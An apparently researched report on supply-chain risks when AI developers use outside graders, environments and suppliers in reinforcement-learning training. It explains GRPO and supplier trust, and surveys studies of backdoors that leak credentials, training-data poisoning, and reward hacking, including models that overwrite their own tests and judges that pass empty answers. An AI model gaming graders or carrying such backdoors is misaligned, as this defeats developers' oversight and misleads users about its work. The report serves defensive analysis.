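# Supply-chain risks from third-party tools and graders in AI training

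## How outside tools and graders enter a training run

AI developers rarely make everything they use to train a large model. They buy practice exercises from specialist firms, pay outside experts to write marking schemes, download free software from public repositories, and sometimes use another company's model to score their own model's work. Supply-chain risk in AI training is the risk that one of these outside parts is faulty, that somebody has tampered with it, that its owner withdraws it, or that a break-in at the supplier exposes how the developer trains. Ordinary software carries much the same risk, since most programs contain code written by outsiders. But in AI training, some outside parts produce the scores the model learns from, so an error in them can affect the model's behaviour in ways that nobody will find by reading code.

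Most outside tools and graders enter during reinforcement learning (RL). Earlier training teaches a model to predict text. In RL, the model attempts tasks, and the score on each attempt determines which behaviour training strengthens. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI around the start of 2026, date the current wave of RL to o1, an OpenAI model trained on maths and coding problems with checkable answers. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributes the major capability gains of the preceding months to the growing amount of computation developers use for RL.

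People in the field use the following terms loosely, so this report defines them. The model in training is the one whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are changing; research papers call it the policy. An environment is the simulated setting in which that model acts, such as a code repository or a copy of a website. A task is one assignment inside an environment and consists of a prompt and a grader. The grader is whatever turns an attempt into a score. A supplier is any outside party whose environment, grader, model, data or software is used in training.

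### One training step

Take a coding exercise. The environment is a repository with a bug in it, plus the tools to read files, edit them and run programs. The prompt asks for a fix, and the grader is a set of tests. A single step then goes like this:

1. The training software draws a task and passes the prompt to the model in training.
2. The model makes several separate attempts, known as rollouts. Its choice of words is partly random, so the attempts differ.
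3. The grader scores each attempt, say 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't.
4. The training software converts the scores into "advantages", which measure how much better or worse each attempt did than the others.
5. It adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce the attempts with a positive advantage, and less likely to produce the rest.

For the fourth item many developers use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Given $G$ attempts at the same task with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

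$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four attempts score 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25, so the successful attempt lies 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{(0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2)/4} \approx 0.433$. Dividing gives +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. (Some software divides by three rather than four inside the square root and gets +1.5 and −0.5, which changes the size of the push but not its direction.)

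Every token, or word fragment, in an attempt receives the advantage of the whole attempt. If the successful fix also deleted a log file, training reinforces the deletion along with the fix. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant in which a grader scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from that point on. Training still depends on the grader in this variant, but at the level of each step.

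GRPO limits how far a model moves in two ways. It clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, which removes the incentive to move that ratio outside a narrow band in one update, and it adds a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from a reference copy of itself. Neither limit checks whether the scores were right. The only information about quality in the calculation is $r_i$. If the grader had given its single 1 to a broken fix, the arithmetic would have been the same and the model would have learned to write the broken fix.

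The formula also explains some of what buyers ask for. When every attempt gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time. Near the bottom of that range, a single verdict has a large effect. If attempts score 1 or 0 and a share $p$ of them pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. For one pass in 64, that is about +7.9, against −0.13 for each failure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, notes that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on tasks that nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail.

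DeepSeek's run used about 144,000 questions with 64 attempts at each, so one pass through the set requires about 9.2 million scores, too many for a person to review. After the run, accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. The formula is still in use two years later. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) restates it, with a score of 1 when an automatic check finds the answer equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise.

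Developers also use graders to filter data for supervised fine-tuning, in which they keep the successful attempts and train the model to imitate them. One employee of an environment startup told Barber and Denain that requests for RL outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one, but sellers often can't tell whether a customer uses their product for RL or to collect examples for fine-tuning.

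### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader is a unit test, a short program that runs a piece of code and checks the result. In a bug-fixing task, some tests fail before the repair and must pass after it, while others already pass and must keep passing. Suppliers need real bugs for this. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, they spend heavily on companies' private code repositories, which contain both the bugs and the engineers' repairs. A developer can then give the model the code from before the repair and test whether it finds the fix. Unit tests are a fairly narrow measure. A researcher at one of the younger AI labs told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same tests although some of them are much better engineering.

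Scripts often grade tasks outside programming. Barber and Denain give the example of a copy of Airbnb in which the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and a script checks the answer. In a copy of Excel, the model might have to build a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the table with a reference solution. One such copy can hold hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment more often holds only one.

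Some tasks have no single right answer for a script to check against, but a reward model can grade them. It learns to output a score from preference data, typically pairs of answers to the same question with the better one marked. DeepSeek used a reward model to grade its maths questions, and built it in-house from its own 7-billion-parameter base model. *DeepSeekMath* warns that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise a model that has since been trained further, and describes retraining the reward model on new attempts mixed with 10 percent of the earlier data. A developer that uses an outside reward model therefore has to account for it becoming outdated.

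Finally, a judge model is a general language model instructed to score an attempt, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. ChinaTalk describes a copy of PowerPoint for which a supplier might hire management consultants and designers to write down what makes a good slide deck. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data company Mercor, gave a legal example in a talk published as Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. Lawyers from large firms invent a case based on their own past work and outline its emails, messages and documents. The model being trained must then work out the maximum liability of an oil-tanker company, and a rubric lists what an accurate answer contains.

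Foody argues that humans should write the grading criteria because a model can't reliably write criteria for its own mistakes. He says it might get half of them right, and that much noise would make training unworkable. He sells the services of human experts, so he has a financial interest in this view, but it does help explain why so much of this work goes to outsiders. The people who can write a rubric for tanker liability mostly don't work at AI companies. Sometimes these outside experts also do the scoring. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) follows Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now tests AI models on cases from her own practice through Mercor. Mercor's experts agree on a rubric with colleagues in their field and use it to grade the responses themselves.

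### The parts around the grader, and where they run

Graders and environments need other software to run, and much of that also comes from outside. Suppliers often deliver an environment as a container, usually in Docker format, which packages a program with the files it needs so that it behaves the same on any machine. A sandbox is a closed-off space where the model's code can run without touching anything else. Environments also draw on package registries, which are public stores of ready-made code that programmers download (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript). An API gateway takes requests from the developer's software, adds the right access keys, and forwards each request to the hosted model that should answer it. Training libraries contain the code for the training loop, from collecting attempts to updating weights.

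| Outside part | When it enters the step | Where it usually runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, reference answers, rubrics | Start of the step, and again at scoring | Developer's machines, as plain files |
| Environment in a container | While the model makes its attempts | Developer's machines or a cloud it rents |
| Sandbox | While the model makes its attempts | Developer's machines, or those of a sandbox service |
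| Packages from a registry | When someone builds the environment, sometimes during an attempt | Developer's machines, after a download |
| Unit test or script | Scoring | Developer's machines, in or beside the environment |
| Reward or judge model with downloadable weights | Scoring | Developer's machines |
| Hosted grader (a judge or reward model behind an API) | Scoring | Its owner's servers |
| API gateway | Between the training software and a hosted grader | Either side |
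| Human graders | Scoring, or writing the rubric beforehand | Supplier's staff and contractors |
| Training library | Throughout, including the weight update | Developer's machines, or those of a training service |

The last column matters because the two arrangements can fail in different ways. A developer can copy a container, inspect it and keep that exact version indefinitely, but running it means running a third party's code inside the developer's own systems. With a hosted grader, the developer runs no outside code, but it sends the attempts to the grader's owner and gets back scores with no direct way to see how they were produced.

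Some developers run the whole training loop on another company's machines. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its coding model Composer on infrastructure from a company called Fireworks. Suppliers can also buy from other suppliers. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that before Mercor bought the startup Deeptune in July 2026, Deeptune was selling replicas of office software both to leading AI developers and to Mercor. A developer that bought from Mercor could therefore have been running Deeptune's software underneath Mercor's tasks without ever dealing with Deeptune.

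### Who sells environments, and for how much

Barber and Denain interviewed nine people by phone and nine more in writing, at environment startups, younger labs and leading AI developers. The interviewees are anonymous and many sell the product they describe, so the prices are best read as what people in the trade quote to each other.

Many specialist startups supply environments, as do older data companies (Mercor, Surge, Handshake, Turing) that began by selling human-labelled data. Software companies such as Salesforce also take part, since they know best how their own products behave. Other environments come from open collections, the best known of which is Prime Intellect's hub. Its environments use a lighter open library called verifiers instead of Docker. Prime Intellect pays bounties for new environments, including adaptations of well-known benchmarks, AI research exercises and textbook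 questions.

Developers buy from outside companies mainly for speed and staff. One founder said the big data companies "have the guys", meaning they can put people on a project faster than a developer could hire them. Poor tasks also waste the computation spent training on them. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the startup Mechanize that a developer spends about $2,400 on computation for each task in RL training, often more than the task itself cost. Buyers therefore care a lot about quality, above all about resistance to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. Developers are moving some of the work in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

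The prices they collected vary widely. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of something like Slack may cost $300,000. Most tasks sell for $200 to $2,000, and $20,000 is possible but rare. Two founders independently said that exclusive rights cost four to five times the ordinary price.

Later figures are higher and harder to trust. Foody gives a range of $50 to $10,000 a task and says that certain leading labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. At the $2,000 he mentions for legal tasks, one such lab would pay Mercor $100 million a month. But Mercor's entire revenue in June 2026 was running at $2 billion a year, or roughly $167 million a month, according to a report by The Information relayed in 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. So either orders of that size are exceptional, or most of the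 tasks in them cost far less than $2,000.

Estimates for the whole market vary even more. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. The investment firm Wing, in *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions a year with coding and computer-use suppliers, and expects growth of three to five times into 2026, which would still be well short of a billion. In *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese write-up of a podcast that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis recorded in July 2026, 许 reports that the leading labs are budgeting more than $10 billion this year, but calls this their data budgets in one place and their budgets for RL environment data in another, which aren't the same thing. Gold cites an estimate from the data firm PitchBook of at least $17 billion for the industry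 of experts who train AI, which may refer to the companies' valuations rather than their annual sales.

Mercor's accounts probably provide the most reliable sales figures. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from companies that build foundation models. That is a rate of more than $1 billion a year, but it includes other kinds of expert labour as well as environments, and nobody has published a reliable figure for environments alone. Computation costs far more. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

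A small purchase can change a model a good deal. Foody reports that 1,800 Mercor tasks and about $500,000 of computation raised the corporate law score of GLM 4.7, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, from 4.7 to 26.6 percent. In a separate case, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, Mercor says it trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on 1,928 tasks and its first-attempt success on 480 others rose from 16.11 to 27.29 percent. Both results come from Mercor, the seller. If they are even roughly right, a couple of thousand outside tasks can greatly improve a model's performance in a field, and as many bad ones could presumably do comparable harm.

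The same tasks may also go to several developers. Sellers like off-the-shelf sets because a further copy costs almost nothing to supply, and Foody says that the younger labs lean towards them. ChinaTalk repeats reports that Chinese labs buy exactly the products that Anthropic and OpenAI have bought, because they consider them proven. Two entrepreneurs passed on to Forbes an estimate from executives at Tencent and ByteDance that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies; again there is no separate figure for environments. Chinese buyers have their own suppliers too, and 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes them tightening their purchasing and blacklisting vendors whose data turned out to be a mess. Developers that buy the same off-the-shelf set all share whatever mistakes its grader makes, while those that pay the premium for exclusivity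 protect their methods from rivals.

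## What a developer trusts a supplier to do

A developer that buys a set of tasks needs the graders to be right and the supplier to deliver what the catalogue describes, keep the order confidential, and stay in business until the run ends. This is usually called trust. Supply-chain guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, defines trust as one element's confidence that another "will behave as expected". *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines it as "accepted dependence". The second definition fits AI training better, because a developer can depend on a grader without having much confidence in it.

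### Four kinds of reliance

Integrity means that a part does what its supplier says it does and nothing else. An environment that runs the promised tests but also sends a copy of every attempt to an unknown server lacks integrity, even if all its scores are right. Avižienis and colleagues define integrity more narrowly, as the absence of improper alterations. Under that definition, a part whose maker built in a hidden function from the start would still have integrity, because nobody altered it.

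A supplier can also violate integrity without touching the scores. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) presents an attack in which a simulator plants hidden behaviour in a model trained inside it, although the attacker can neither see nor change the rewards. The demonstration involves a small wheeled robot at an intersection, so it's unclear how well the attack would work on language models. Still, a developer that writes its own grader but buys the environment shouldn't assume it controls what the model learns.

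Reliability means that the part does its job correctly, which includes serving the developer's purpose as well as matching the product description. A grader can have perfect integrity and poor reliability, for example if it runs exactly the tests in the catalogue but those tests accept broken code. Avižienis and colleagues count a service as failing when it departs from its specification or when the specification didn't properly describe the intended function. A rubric that rewards thoroughness may match its description exactly and still train a model to pad its answers.

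Confidentiality means the supplier doesn't disclose what it learns from the work. Orders for tasks show which skills the developer wants its next model to have, and the model's attempts at them show how good it already is.

Availability means the part is there when the run needs it, in the version the developer tested. Its loss is usually the easiest failure to notice. If a hosted grader stops responding, scoring stops and an engineer finds out quickly, whereas a wrong score or a copied file triggers no alert.

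### Four conditions of a supplier

Any of these failures can happen without malice. NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management* includes poor development practices among its examples of risk, along with tampering, theft and malicious insertions. Suppliers can be careless, compromised by an outsider, caught between conflicting interests, or hostile.

Carelessness covers slips and lack of skill. Suppose an engineer in a hurry writes a grader for expense-report tasks. The grader checks that the model filed a report but never compares the amounts with the receipts, so the model learns to file reports with made-up amounts. Real buyers complain of similar work. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many suppliers have an AI system throw together buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training.

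A compromised supplier may be honest and competent. For example, an attacker could steal a password at a firm that sells coding environments and replace one container with a version whose grader gives full marks to code with a particular security hole. The firm, unaware of the change, would keep selling the container.

A supplier with conflicting interests gains from something the developer would object to, even though it doesn't set out to harm anyone. For example, a company might host a judge model and also sell its own coding assistant. If its contract lets it review stored attempts "to improve the service", its product team could use them to find out what a rival's next model will do well. A business deal can quickly put a supplier in this position, even if its staff do nothing differently. After Meta's deal with Scale AI, a data supplier that also served OpenAI and Google, Fortune's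 *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) described concern that Meta could learn about its rivals' AI development. OpenAI phased out its work with Scale, and Google reportedly planned to leave too.

A hostile supplier intends the harm. For example, an intelligence service might set up a front company that sells good environments at low prices, and design one task out of several hundred to train a backdoor into the model. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The other tasks would be excellent, because the company would need repeat business.

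The table crosses the four kinds of reliance with the four conditions. All sixteen entries are invented.

| | Careless | Compromised by an outsider | Conflicting interests | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Leftover debugging code stores every attempt | Attacker replaces a container | Supplier passes off machine-written tasks as experts' work | Supplier builds in a backdoor |
| Reliability | Tests let wrong answers pass | Attacker changes the answer key | Supplier ships tasks it knows are faulty, to get paid on time | Supplier deliberately marks unsafe code as good |
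| Confidentiality | Orders sit on an unprotected server | Attacker copies orders and attempts | Supplier's new owner builds competing models | Supplier collects attempts for a foreign government |
| Availability | Host lets a server licence lapse | Ransomware shuts down a hosted grader | Owner cuts off a competitor | Owner withdraws the grader in the middle of a run |

The checks worth making depend on what could go wrong with the supplier. Reading 50 random tasks will probably reveal a careless supplier's recurring mistakes, but a hostile supplier expects the sample and prepares for it. Background checks on the company help against hostility and conflicting interests but do little about a stolen password.

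### Where the subject ends

Poisoned web data is a closely related risk. Developers collect enormous amounts of text from public sites, some of which an attacker can edit. But the site owners never promised the developer anything, so there is no supplier to question and no contract to enforce. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, where they treat tampering with the public web as practical and note that researchers have studied the infiltration of outside contractors much less.

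Reward hacking has the same effect on the weights whether the developer built the grader or bought it. A researcher told Barber and Denain that a model may cheat on a bug-fixing task by looking up later versions of the code, which contain the fix. If the developer's own staff left those versions in the repository, they can remove them the same afternoon, but a developer that bought the flawed task from a supplier may have neither the access nor the right to correct it.

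Plug-ins and other tools that a model uses after release can do serious damage, but they don't change its weights, and their influence ends when the operator disconnects them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) assigns data collection, post-training, packaging and tool use to separate stages. A purchased grader doesn't fit neatly into one stage, because the survey puts reward hacking under post-training and vulnerable software dependencies under packaging.

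### Hard cases

A developer can run an open-weight judge, a judge model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. The judge's owner can't withdraw that copy, and the attempts being judged stay in-house as long as the surrounding software doesn't send them out. This largely resolves concerns about availability and confidentiality, but not integrity and reliability. The judge may still score badly or contain a backdoor, and nobody can rule out a backdoor by inspecting its billions of weights. The organisation that trained the judge is still a supplier, even if it has never heard of the developer.

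When a developer uses its own older model as a grader, no supplier is directly involved, but suppliers' errors may still affect the scores if the developer trained that model with purchased graders. The developer would have to check how the older model was trained before calling it independent of suppliers.

A contractor may secretly write a task with a rival's model. Barber and Denain quote a researcher who worries about contractors taking this shortcut and "just using LLMs". The task may work exactly as the supplier says, so that only the claim about its origin is false. Boyens, Smith and colleagues, in *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations*, list counterfeit products alongside malicious and vulnerable ones, and a task like this seems comparable to a counterfeit. Integrity therefore has to cover claims about what a part is as well as what it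 does. The false claim also matters in practice, because the contractor may have pasted the developer's confidential brief into the rival's service, and the reference answers may repeat the rival model's mistakes.

A supplier can sell the same correct environment to two competitors without breaking a promise if the contract allowed resale, but not if the first buyer paid for exclusivity. The case is less clear when the first buyer's model finds a way to cheat the grader, the supplier fixes the grader, and the second buyer receives the improved version. The second buyer has then benefited from the first buyer's training run. Whether that breaches confidentiality depends on what the contract says about feedback, so buyers would do well to settle those terms beforehand.

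### Why a grader deserves more scrutiny than ordinary software

Developers already vet the software they buy. The argument for stricter treatment of outside graders goes like this:

1. A grader's scores determine which behaviour training strengthens.
2. The resulting changes stay in the weights after the developer removes the grader.
3. Developers can't easily trace a behaviour back to the scores that caused it.
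4. A faulty grader therefore does damage that is harder to undo than the damage from most faulty software, so developers should check graders more strictly before use.

The claim about scores follows directly from the GRPO formula. Like a grader, a compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) shapes the finished product, and a faulty one can spoil everything engineers build with it. Avižienis and colleagues recognise faulty tools as a source of faults for this reason. But engineers can usually replace a compiler and rebuild the product at modest cost, while rebuilding a model means repeating part of a very expensive training run.

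*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether a backdoor persists through further training. The researchers planted a backdoor in three coding models. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the model issued a command that uploaded a file of credentials to an attacker's server. The researchers then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on clean examples, followed by 150 steps of RL. Fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate from 100 percent to 8 percent in the smallest model, 20 percent in the middle one and 7 percent in the largest. RL left those rates almost unchanged, at 7, 20 and 8 percent respectively.

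In that experiment, the supplier provided the starting model, and the attacker planted the backdoor by supervised training. The result shows that unwanted behaviour can persist through further training, but not how easily a grader could have introduced it.

Tracing is hard because each training example changes a very large number of weights by tiny amounts. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) says this is why attribution methods have only a weak signal to work with, and *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) identifies a particular gap in the RL phase. Both propose partial remedies. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested how reliable such methods are. He planted a behaviour with a known cause during GRPO training and tried to find the attempts that had taught it. Ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, with no regard to the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times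 better than chance. That matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three runs, so much of the apparent success in tracing was not real. One signal held up in all three runs. This is one independent researcher's work on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and better methods may follow.

Poor records make tracing harder still. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford cybersecurity centre GCSCC, warns that annotation errors from outside vendors become difficult to trace once a developer has used the data. Of the 18 people who answered a survey at the workshop behind the report, 78 percent said that their organisation had only limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The participants weren't a sample of leading AI developers.

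The argument is mostly sound, but it depends partly on the developer's habits. A developer that records which supplier each task came from and saves copies of the model during training can retrain from a copy saved before the bad tasks. That may be expensive, but it doesn't require anyone to solve attribution. The argument also applies much more to integrity and reliability than to the other two kinds of reliance. A leaked order or an outage at a grader's host is similar to the same event at any other software company. The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* reaches the compatible conclusion that access controls, monitoring and encryption address many risks to AI data, but don't adequately address poisoned training data or backdoors.

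### Would other training dilute the harm, or final tests catch it?

A large training run draws on many suppliers, so the good tasks can partly offset ordinary mistakes in a few bad ones. If one set of tests rewards sloppy code and thousands of other tasks penalise it, the other tasks will push the model back towards careful code.

But because GRPO compares attempts only within a task, a false pass gets the same advantage whether the run contains a thousand other tasks or a million. Its effect is diluted only if other updates push the weights in the opposite direction, and there may be none if one supplier provides all the tasks on a subject such as maritime law. A backdoor's trigger never appears in the clean tasks, so training on them does little to remove the response it triggers.

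Souly and colleagues tested dilution directly in pretraining. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 100 such documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The poisoned text made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. In fine-tuning experiments, too, the number of bad examples mattered far more than their share of the data. None of these experiments used a grader, but *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that 200 poisoned samples were enough in RL with automatic checks, regardless of the dataset's size.

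Clean training after the bad examples helps. Souly and colleagues saw one of their backdoors weaken slowly under it, and the fall to 7–20 percent in the coding models is substantial. But an attacker can prepare for it. When Zhan and colleagues refined the backdoor in the middle-sized model before handing the model over, the backdoor still worked 74 percent of the time after fine-tuning and 76 percent after RL.

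Final tests would also catch some harm, particularly a careless supplier's errors in a skill that the tests cover. They are much less likely to catch backdoors, because ordinary tests don't contain the trigger. After all training, the middle-sized model solved 9 percent of the bug-fixing tasks in a standard benchmark with either version of the backdoor, although one version was nearly four times as likely as the other to leak credentials when triggered. Neither leaked them in 100 trials without the trigger. Tests can also miss careless errors if the developer buys them from the company that sold it the training tasks, since both sets may share a blind spot. When a final test fails, the developer has already paid for the run and still has to work out which supplier was responsible.

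## Graders that score wrongly

Every grader makes some mistakes, even one from an honest supplier. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the harm from a mistake depends less on how often it happens than on whether the model can learn to cause it. A grader that misjudges one attempt in ten at random will mostly slow training, while one that gives full marks for a particular phrase can ruin the model, even if the model hardly ever used the phrase before.

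### Random errors

Call the false-pass rate $a$ and the false-fail rate $b$, and suppose that neither depends on what the attempt contains. A right attempt then scores 1 with probability $1-b$, and a wrong one with probability $a$. The average gap between them is

$$(1-b)-a = 1-a-b$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, right attempts average 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, so the gap is 0.7 instead of 1. Statisticians call this gap Youden's index, or $J$. As long as $a+b$ is below 1, right attempts earn more on average and training pushes the model towards them. At exactly 1, the scores carry no information about which attempts are right. Above 1, wrong attempts earn more on average, and training makes the model worse.

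A single update can still go the wrong way. In the earlier example, only one of the four attempts is right. If the grader also passes a wrong one by mistake, the mean score and the standard deviation both become 0.5.

| Attempt | Correct score | Advantage | Score with one false pass | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |
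| 4 (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |

Training now reinforces the second, incorrect attempt as strongly as the right one, and it reinforces the right one about 40 percent less than before. But if the error was random, the grader will probably fail the next attempt of the same kind, and over thousands of tasks such errors won't consistently reinforce any particular behavior.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, put this into an equation. Let $p$ be the share of the model's attempts at a task that are wrong, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the scores. Then

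$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ alone decides whether wrong attempts become rarer or more common. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise affects how long training takes but not its final result. But the delay can be considerable. Doubling a long training run cuts the remaining wrong attempts to about a quarter with a perfect grader, but only halves them if the grader has any false fails. They also trained a small Qwen model on Python tasks with artificial noise, and accuracy on held-out tasks rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

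Other experiments partly support the theory. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, the researchers reversed the scores on 40 percent of the questions, and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still climbed from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9 percent when the scores were correct. At 50 percent, where $J$ is zero, it learned nothing. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30 percent, although $J$ was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower progress. Real runs also stop when the budget runs out, and they often penalise drift from the starting model, which the simple equation leaves out. In a study with both features, random errors reduced performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. It's therefore safer to say that random errors usually, rather than always, do no more than slow learning.

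False passes also seem to harm training more than false fails. When Rad and colleagues held $J$ at 0.3, the model finished at 14.6 percent if most errors were false passes and at 16.0 percent if most were false fails, compared with 20.8 percent with clean scores.

Wrong answer keys, by contrast, contain the same mistake every time, so repetition doesn't average it out. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the false reference answers came from the model's own typical errors. Accuracy across five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the answers were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A contractor who secretly uses a language model, as in the earlier case, could supply such an answer key.

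### Errors the model can learn to trigger

Suppose honest work succeeds on 10 percent of some hard tasks. The grader never fails a right answer, and it passes 2 percent of ordinary wrong ones. But it also passes 80 percent of attempts that follow one pattern, say a closing statement that all checks have succeeded, with no solution above it. The average scores are

$$\text{honest work: } 0.10 \times 1 + 0.90 \times 0.02 = 0.118 \qquad \text{pattern: } 0.80$$

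The pattern earns nearly seven times as much reward as honest work. A routine check before the purchase would probably have missed it. If the pattern appears in one wrong attempt per thousand, a sample of 500 wrong attempts has a 61 percent chance of containing no example, and even a very large sample would raise the measured false-pass rate only from 2 percent to 2.08 percent. The developer would record an error rate of about 2 percent, which is accurate for the model as it was at the time of the check.

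$J$ gives no warning either. It's 0.98 in the routine check, and it would still be positive, at 0.2, even if every wrong attempt used the pattern. A correct attempt scores 1 and the pattern scores 0.80, but the model has the skill to get a hard task right only some of the time, while the pattern takes no skill and works on every task. As the pattern spreads, the model also makes fewer honest attempts, and training can't reinforce right answers that the model has stopped producing.

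On harder tasks, a loophole can pass less often and still beat honest work. In this example, it has to pass more than about 12 percent of the time. If honest work succeeded only 2 percent of the time, the threshold would be about 4 percent. So a minor flaw in the grader is most worth exploiting on hard tasks like those that Barber and Denain's interviewees accepted, which had pass rates of 2 to 3 percent.

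*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports a controlled test of such errors on a relatively simple task with planted flaws. On arithmetic tasks of this kind, Gupta and Joshi report that the model reached 85.6 percent accuracy with a correct grader. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", true accuracy ended at 0.6 percent. When it accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because it earned too little reward compared with honest work. The harm depended on how much more reward the trigger earned than other attempts, multiplied by how often the model used it at the start. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* also warns that neither the overall error rate nor $J$ predicts which outcome will follow.

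A loophole is harmless until a model finds it, and some models find loopholes more readily than others. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the model could overwrite its own tests. Of eight models trained by RL alone, two learned to do this. In another part of the study, six models first learned from example solutions, of which only 1.2 percent contained cheating. Two of the six, both from the Qwen family, began to cheat within 100 steps of RL, and their true performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all. Suppliers sell example solutions as well as graders, so a carelessly prepared batch of examples could teach a model to look for flaws in another supplier's tests.

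False fails can also shape behaviour. One model learned to answer in Chinese because a maths checker rejected answers in English. This workaround is harmless by comparison, but a developer who bought that checker to train a model in maths would also have changed the model's language unintentionally.

A grader can also become less accurate during a run, even if nobody changes it, because the model's wrong answers become more convincing as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers that rejected 68 percent of wrong attempts from a weak model but only 17 percent from a strong one, although this result comes from outside RL. In a training run where a weak judge scored answers against medical rubrics, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39 to 65 percent. There was no such trend with a stronger judge.

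### Judges that pass an empty answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered the best-known exploitable error through a failed training run, which they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model, which received the question, the reference answer and the attempt, and replied YES or NO. During the run, the attempts shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the model being trained drifted rapidly away from its starting point. Instead of solving problems, it wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the judge kept replying YES. According to Gupta and Joshi, about 94 percent of the trained model's outputs ended up as "Thought Process:".

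The researchers then tried ten such inputs on other judges. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were openings, including the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The researchers submitted each input as the answer to about 18,000 questions from five collections, ranging from school arithmetic to general knowledge. None of the inputs contains an answer, so every YES from a judge counts as a false pass.

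| Judge | Average false-pass rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
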